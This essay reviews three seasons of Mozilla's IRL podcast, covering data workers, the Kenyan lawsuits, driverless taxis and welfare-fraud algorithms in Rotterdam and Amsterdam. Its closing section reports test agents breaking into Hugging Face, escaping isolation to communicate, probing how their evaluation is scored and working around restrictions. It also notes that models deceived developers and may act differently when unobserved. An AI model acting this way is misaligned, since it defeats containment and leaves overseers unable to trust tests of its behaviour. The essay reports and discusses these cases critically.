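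Pawloski's group, Turkopticon, collected a few thousand signatures against mass rejections. It also brought a worker who had lost her livelihood this way to a meeting with Amazon. According to Pawloski, Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair but said it could not remove them from workers' records. The writers' strike cost studios hundreds of millions of dollars, but Amazon could ignore the petition at little cost. Mechanical Turk's workers are scattered, and Amazon can close any of their accounts.

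On 1 May 2023, 150 content moderators in Nairobi, Kenya, voted to form a union. A newer group, the Data Labelers Association, campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) describes a workforce that often earns just a few dollars a day. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court recently ruled that outsourced workers can join unions and benefit from collective agreements, which may also help data workers.

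### Consent from artists

Holly Herndon, a musician in Berlin, lets other people use her voice. She trained a set of tools called Holly+ on hours of her own singing, and anyone can use the simplest version online. A cooperative votes on what to do with the voice. It has sold works that people made with her voice and spent the profits on more tools.

Herndon said that this wouldn't suit everyone, and it wasn't always comfortable for her. In Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice*, she recalled her British partner testing the live version. Hearing her voice with his accent was so uncanny that she had to leave the room.

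Herndon's company Spawning offers tools that let artists opt out of training data, and says it has helped more than 10,000 artists do so. Opting out is weaker than consent, because it depends on artists discovering that a dataset includes their work and on AI companies respecting their wishes.

Rory Kenny's company Loudly makes an AI music generator and employs musicians to record sounds for it. Kenny said he would never take music from the internet without the right to do so, and that he'd be "shocked to learn" a company had trained AI on his own music. But Loudly also trains its next models on the tunes people create in its app, Music Maker Jam. It mentions this in the terms and conditions, though some users may still be surprised to learn of it.

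Enongo Lumumba-Kasongo, who raps as Sammus and studies AI and hip hop at Brown University, raised a problem that permission to use recordings doesn't solve. When she asked ChatGPT for a verse in her style, the rhymes were awful, but it got her subjects right: being a geek, academia, and life as a Black woman. She called it "almost like a shadow version of my material" and began to wonder how to make art that such a system couldn't read. Lawrence had thought something similar about Patois.

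Voice cloning worried her more, because it lets anyone perform as a Black artist and keep the money. Rappers are especially exposed because they fit more words into a line than pop singers do, which leaves more speech to copy. When she lent her own voice to a mobile game, her team had it rap in gibberish they called "raplish". She argued that artists need decent living conditions whatever happens with AI, so that being able to eat doesn't depend on the effects of a new tool.

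### Does putting people first pay?

When Todd asked whether it is possible to put people before profits, Navrina Singh said yes, and that companies that do so "are the enterprises that are going to win" because people will trust them. Singh runs Credo AI, which sells companies tools for checking their AI systems against regulations and their own stated values. In Mozilla's *Crash Test Dummies*, she gave the example of a large financial company that wanted fair systems partly to keep the trust of the banks it serves.

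This works if the people a company might harm are also customers who can leave. Mathenge's team were not OpenAI's customers, and their treatment doesn't seem to have slowed ChatGPT's growth. Also, if treating people well is always the best way to make money, a company can put profit first and get the same result. The slogan "people over profit" only means something when the two conflict, and Singh didn't discuss such a case.

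Mercy Mutemi, a Kenyan lawyer who has represented close to 200 data workers, assumed they always conflict. Companies "are always going to care about their profit", she said, so regulation has to come first. Singh also wanted more regulation, which would bring Credo AI more customers. Mutemi and Singh therefore disagree mainly about what companies would do without regulation.

A company's good intentions can also weaken over time. Sama began in 2008 as a non-profit that brought digital work to poor people, later became a for-profit company, and advertised itself as an ethical supplier of AI data. A few years earlier, it would have been a plausible guest for this season. Andriy Mulyar said that running a business gave Nomic the capital to work on GPT4All without expecting direct revenue from it, but this presumably depends on its investors' patience.

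David Evan Harris wanted companies to have internal reviewers with no stake in shipping a product. In Mozilla's first episode, he said these reviewers should be able to ask for another month of testing, or for an outside opinion on whether the system is fair and safe.

This is the season's most practical suggestion for a company with no plans to become a cooperative. But the company would still pay the reviewer and could overrule or dismiss them. Meta had laid off Harris himself. A reviewer would need the power to delay a release and some protection against being fired for using it. A company under pressure is unlikely to grant either unless the law requires it.

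### The Kenyan cases against Meta and Sama

When asked how to challenge companies like Meta from Kenya, Mutemi said, "You sue them." Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, had sued Meta in May 2022, and another 43 moderators later sued too, according to *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026). The second case grew to about 185 people. They say they lost their jobs unfairly when Meta's moderation contract passed from Sama to another company, Majorel, and that Majorel refused to hire them.

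Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no power over a foreign company. A judge disagreed in April 2023 and later sent the parties to mediation. Coda Story reported that the mediation collapsed on 16 October, eight days before Mutemi's episode came out. Musambi (2024) reports in *Kenya* that Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction in September 2024.

So Mutemi was right that Kenyans can sue Meta at home, but it is still unclear whether they can win. HapaKenya (2026) reported in April that legal experts expected the cases to continue, and there is no sign since then of a ruling on whether Meta owes the moderators anything. The moderators are asking for $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each, which is so much that they would probably get far less even if they won.

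Mutemi's larger hope was that regulation would come first, and that has gone worse. Atieno and colleagues describe how Sama took its legal troubles to Kenya's president. In December 2024, President William Ruto told an audience that he was changing the law so that nobody could take such companies to court again. In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that the government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

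Those jobs have not been secure. In February 2026 Sama workers told Swedish newspapers that they were labelling private footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people having sex and using the toilet. Less than two months later Meta ended the contract, and Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice. Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). The timing makes this look like punishment for speaking out, but doesn't prove that it was.

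The smart glasses contract ended after bad press, not a court ruling, so it is weak evidence for the warning by Mutemi's critics that lawsuits would drive foreign companies away. It does illustrate how little protection workers have when their employer depends on one large client. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the group's complaint that workers have to pursue the contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work.

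Kenya could make clients share responsibility for their contractors' workers, but the rule would apply only there. Meta's contractors had already moved some moderation to Ghana, where moderators were preparing lawsuits of their own by April 2025.

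## Which risks did the show take seriously, and who did it hold accountable?

Season 6 had episodes on surveillance, gig work, maps, elections and health. Larsen told Practical AI in 2022 that the team wanted to talk about a "more like you and me real-life kind of future" rather than robots and science fiction, because AI affects even people who aren't online. Mozilla's *Season 6* (2022) lists guests such as a delivery driver in Ecuador and a software engineer who built a set of skin images for Black patients after losing his wife to skin cancer. The season also covered "killer robots", treating them as something people decide to build. Laura Nolan quit Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to recognise people and objects in drone footage. In Mozilla's *The Tech We Won't Build* (2022), she said that if we can't agree to keep AI out of the riskiest decisions,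 there is little hope for job applications and welfare benefits.

When the interviewer asked who is accountable for AI, Larsen named businesses and governments as well as Big Tech. Larsen also passed on a complaint from the leader of Ecuador's delivery workers, who said the government was so scared of falling behind in AI that it demanded almost nothing of the delivery platforms. The third episode of Season 7, *Crash Test Dummies* (7 November 2023), returned to governments and to welfare.

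### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

In August 2023 California allowed Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise to run as many driverless taxis in San Francisco as they wanted. Julia Friedlander, who managed automated driving policy for the city's transport agency, told Mozilla that the cars kept to the speed limit but sometimes got in the way of firefighters. The fire service had filed written reports on more than 75 such incidents that year, about one every three days.

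Friedlander wanted the state to set minimum standards for the cars, not ban them, and to let each company expand in steps as its cars proved themselves. The city couldn't do this itself because only the state regulates driverless cars. The city also lacked the data, since companies had to report mileage and collisions but not near misses or blocked streets.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit before the episode came out. A human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her, and officials accused Cruise of withholding footage. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxis a month later.

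Waymo has done far better. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. It says the 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three instead of 58. Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on its estimate of how often people crash on the same roads, but that estimate would have to be very wrong to reverse a difference this large.

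This makes Todd's closing advice, to "move slowly and repair things", look too simple. Slowing down Cruise would have protected people, but slowing down Waymo would probably have caused more injuries, since many passengers would have made the same trips in ordinary cars. Friedlander's proposal handles both cases, as long as regulators measure the right things. Waymo's figures count crashes, not how often its cars block fire engines. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many Waymo cars stopped in the road that the company suspended its service.

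### How Rotterdam scored people on welfare

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, to choose which of them to investigate for fraud. Investigators could search people's homes, sometimes without notice. Justin-Casimir Braun and colleagues at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, sent over 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam gave them a complete model.

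The city refused to hand over the training data and sent charts of it instead. Braun then found the data, 12,707 records without names, in the code of the file that displayed the charts. He told Todd that he danced in the kitchen for ten minutes.

Todd said in the episode that the developers had assigned scores to 315 attributes, such as age, language and number of children. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, however, the developers chose the attributes, but the model learned how much weight to give each one from past investigations. Every training record described someone the city had already investigated and was labelled to show whether they had broken the rules, deliberately or not.

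Training produced 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and the answers led to a number. Each new tree corrected some of the errors left by earlier trees. The software combined the 500 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores.

Some of the attributes were caseworkers' opinions, including what they thought of a person's appearance. Braun said caseworkers were instructed to note if a woman wasn't wearing makeup.

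To isolate the effect of gender, Lighthouse made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and left everything else the same. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score. In the same kind of test, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to get one as people with good Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high-risk score as a single Dutch man. Age had the largest effect of any attribute, and younger people got higher scores, although only 52 of the 12,707 records were of people under 27.

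Rotterdam treated people as more suspicious because they were women or spoke poor Dutch. But the tests can't show whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men, because the city withheld the labels recording who had broken the rules. Lighthouse explains this limit in its methodology, but the episode omits it.

Braun also said the system "barely works at all". Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks found a violation about 21% of the time, so if the 50% refers to that rate, around 32% of the people the model picked had broken a rule, and the other two thirds or so were investigated needlessly.

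Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes Imane, a woman the city investigated repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong. In a story carried by the Pulitzer Center, she recalls officials suspending her benefits for two days because she had brought the wrong bank statements, and says it took her two years to recover.

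The city's code included a test for whether the model picked too many people from particular groups, but Rotterdam confirmed that it never ran the test. Other internal checks found bias that the city couldn't remove, and it stopped using the model in 2021, before Lighthouse published anything.

### The Blueprint, and a city that tried to do better

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in the episode that the public is taking part in an experiment in which developers release unfinished systems, collect data on what happens to people, and use it to build the next version. He said this isn't necessarily bad. Rotterdam arguably gave people less protection than a medical trial, where participants agree to take part and somebody checks whether the treatment is hurting them.

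Venkatasubramanian had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. As he explained it, developers should show that a system is safe and effective before they use it, and involve the people it will affect in the design. Systems shouldn't discriminate, and organisations should use personal data only for the task at hand. Someone who is refused a loan should be able to find out why. He didn't mention that the Blueprint also says people should be able to turn to a human instead of an automated system.

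David Evan Harris made a related point in the season's first episode, where his main worry was disinformation. He said that many people don't see bias as a danger, but that if a bank denies you a mortgage because of your race, "that's danger to me". He didn't know of a bank whose LLM had done this, but he worried that nobody would notice because nobody had tested for it.

Amsterdam did test, and it followed most of the Blueprint's other advice. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The model used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The council persuaded the city to drop some characteristics, but in March 2022 asked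 it to abandon the project. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

The city carried on. In its first test the model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. Lighthouse Reports also compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the answer depended on what it measured:

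| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those whose application was fine | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. If two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, reducing the gap on one measure widens it on another. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

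Amsterdam tried to reduce the model's bias against non-Western applicants by reweighting the training data. Past cases in which these applicants had made errors counted for less, and cases in which their applications were fine counted for more. The bias nearly vanished in testing, but when the city used the model on real applications in the summer of 2023, it came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators, who were hardly any more likely than before to find a problem. Amsterdam shelved the model in late November 2023, about three weeks after the episode came out.

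Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, roughly the reverse of the first model's bias. That model made different mistakes from the people it was meant to replace, although Todd had said that algorithms can amplify the human bias in a welfare system.

The testing worked, since the city found the problem and stopped. The consultation was less successful. Venkatasubramanian wanted everyone affected to take part, and in Amsterdam they did, but they had no power to refuse.

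Neither the Blueprint nor European law has yet given them much more. The Blueprint was never binding, and the Pulitzer Center reports that the Trump administration rescinded it. In the episode, Navrina Singh of Credo AI hoped the EU would pass its AI Act by the end of 2023, but it passed in 2024. The Act classes systems that help decide who gets welfare as high-risk and requires their registration. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare.

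### From power to profit to private life

Season 8, "AI and Us", ran for four episodes in June and July 2025. Mozilla's *Season 8* (2025) describes one episode on racial bias and privacy in dating apps and another on brain data, whose guests include a paralysed man who moved his hand using an implant. In the third, a Chicago campaigner talks about trying to stop AI surveillance that brought armed police to people's neighbourhoods. The last covers AI's energy use and features Holly Alpine, who left Microsoft because it was selling AI tools to oil and gas companies.

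The season has no fifth episode. TuneIn lists "The Tech Swindler" under the show for 19 August 2025, but it is an episode of another podcast, *Techish*, about a con artist who fooled Silicon Valley startups and about people becoming addicted to chatbots. People of Color in Tech (2025) posted the last episode of Season 8 for *Techish* listeners on the same day, so the two shows were evidently swapping episodes. IRL released a bonus episode, "Watching the Watchers", in December. Todd recorded it live in Barcelona with activist Simona Levi and designer Airi Dordas, who discussed using AI to watch people in power.

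| | Season 6 (2022) | Season 7 (2023) | Season 8 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes harm | Big Tech, armies, police and governments | AI companies, their contractors, and public bodies that use or permit untested systems | Makers of dating apps and other personal technology, city authorities, suppliers to oil companies |
| Who suffers it | Minorities under surveillance, gig workers, people missing from the data | Data workers, artists, language communities, welfare recipients, road users | App users, residents of watched neighbourhoods, the environment |
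| Main remedy | Refuse to build it, or build your own | Unions, lawsuits, outside audits and regulation | Better products, local campaigns, more disclosure |

Season 6 started from the growing gap in power between those who benefit from AI and those it harms, which Mozilla's *AI in Real Life* (2022) called the top challenge to the internet's health. In the same announcement, Larsen said the team wanted to feature people developing AI that "puts people ahead of profits", the next season's slogan. In TechRepublic's *Top challenge to internet health is AI power disparity and harm*, she said the harm falls disproportionately on people "who are not advantaged by global systems of power".

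That older framing suits *Crash Test Dummies* better than Season 7's theme. Rotterdam carelessly used its power over people who had nowhere else to go, and it wasn't trying to make a profit. Season 8 starts from Todd's love life, city and memories. This probably makes it easier for listeners to see what AI has to do with them, but people using dating apps have more choice than people on welfare.

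The remedies in Season 6 relied heavily on individual conscience. Yves Moreau, a Belgian engineering professor, said tech workers' "superpower" is that they can get up from their chairs and find another job. He also asked academic journals to investigate about 60 papers, many on recognising persecuted minorities by their faces or DNA, and got eight retracted. Google pulled out of Project Maven after 4,000 employees signed a petition, but the Pentagon continued with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The unions and lawsuits in Season 7 are slower, but they don't depend on finding a company whose staff object.

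### What about AI that its developers can't control?

All three seasons contain very little about AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. In most of the stories, people either built a system to do roughly what it did or didn't check what it would do. The driverless cars come closest, but a car that blocks a fire engine isn't trying to get around a rule. In *Crash Test Dummies*, Todd mentioned that many people fear what the AI behind ChatGPT could do, then immediately said that "AI is already everywhere". A year earlier, Mozilla's *2022 Internet Health Report Podcast Spotlights People Reclaiming Power Over AI* (2022) had described AI as "very seldom even particularly intelligent".

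That description was fair in 2022 but isn't now. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, where Sasha Luccioni worked when she appeared on the show. METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents OpenAI believed it had isolated were communicating on an unauthorised message board. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In October, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

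A defender of the show could argue that Rotterdam's model was already hurting people in ways journalists could measure, while loss of control was mostly speculation in 2023. That justifies covering welfare in a documentary with only five short episodes. It is a weaker excuse for 2025, because by then researchers had caught models deceiving their developers in experiments. Ease of measurement is also a poor guide to how bad a harm could become.

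The defender could add, mostly rightly, that both problems call for outside scrutiny. METR could find out what OpenAI's agents had done because it was independent and had access, and Lighthouse needed the same in Rotterdam. But Lighthouse's method won't work as well on agents. Lighthouse could change one attribute, rerun the model and trust the answer because the model gave the same score whether or not anyone was testing it. An agent that tries to find out how a test is scored may behave differently once the test is over. Even Amsterdam's model, which couldn't react to being tested, looked fair in the city's tests but then failed on real applications.
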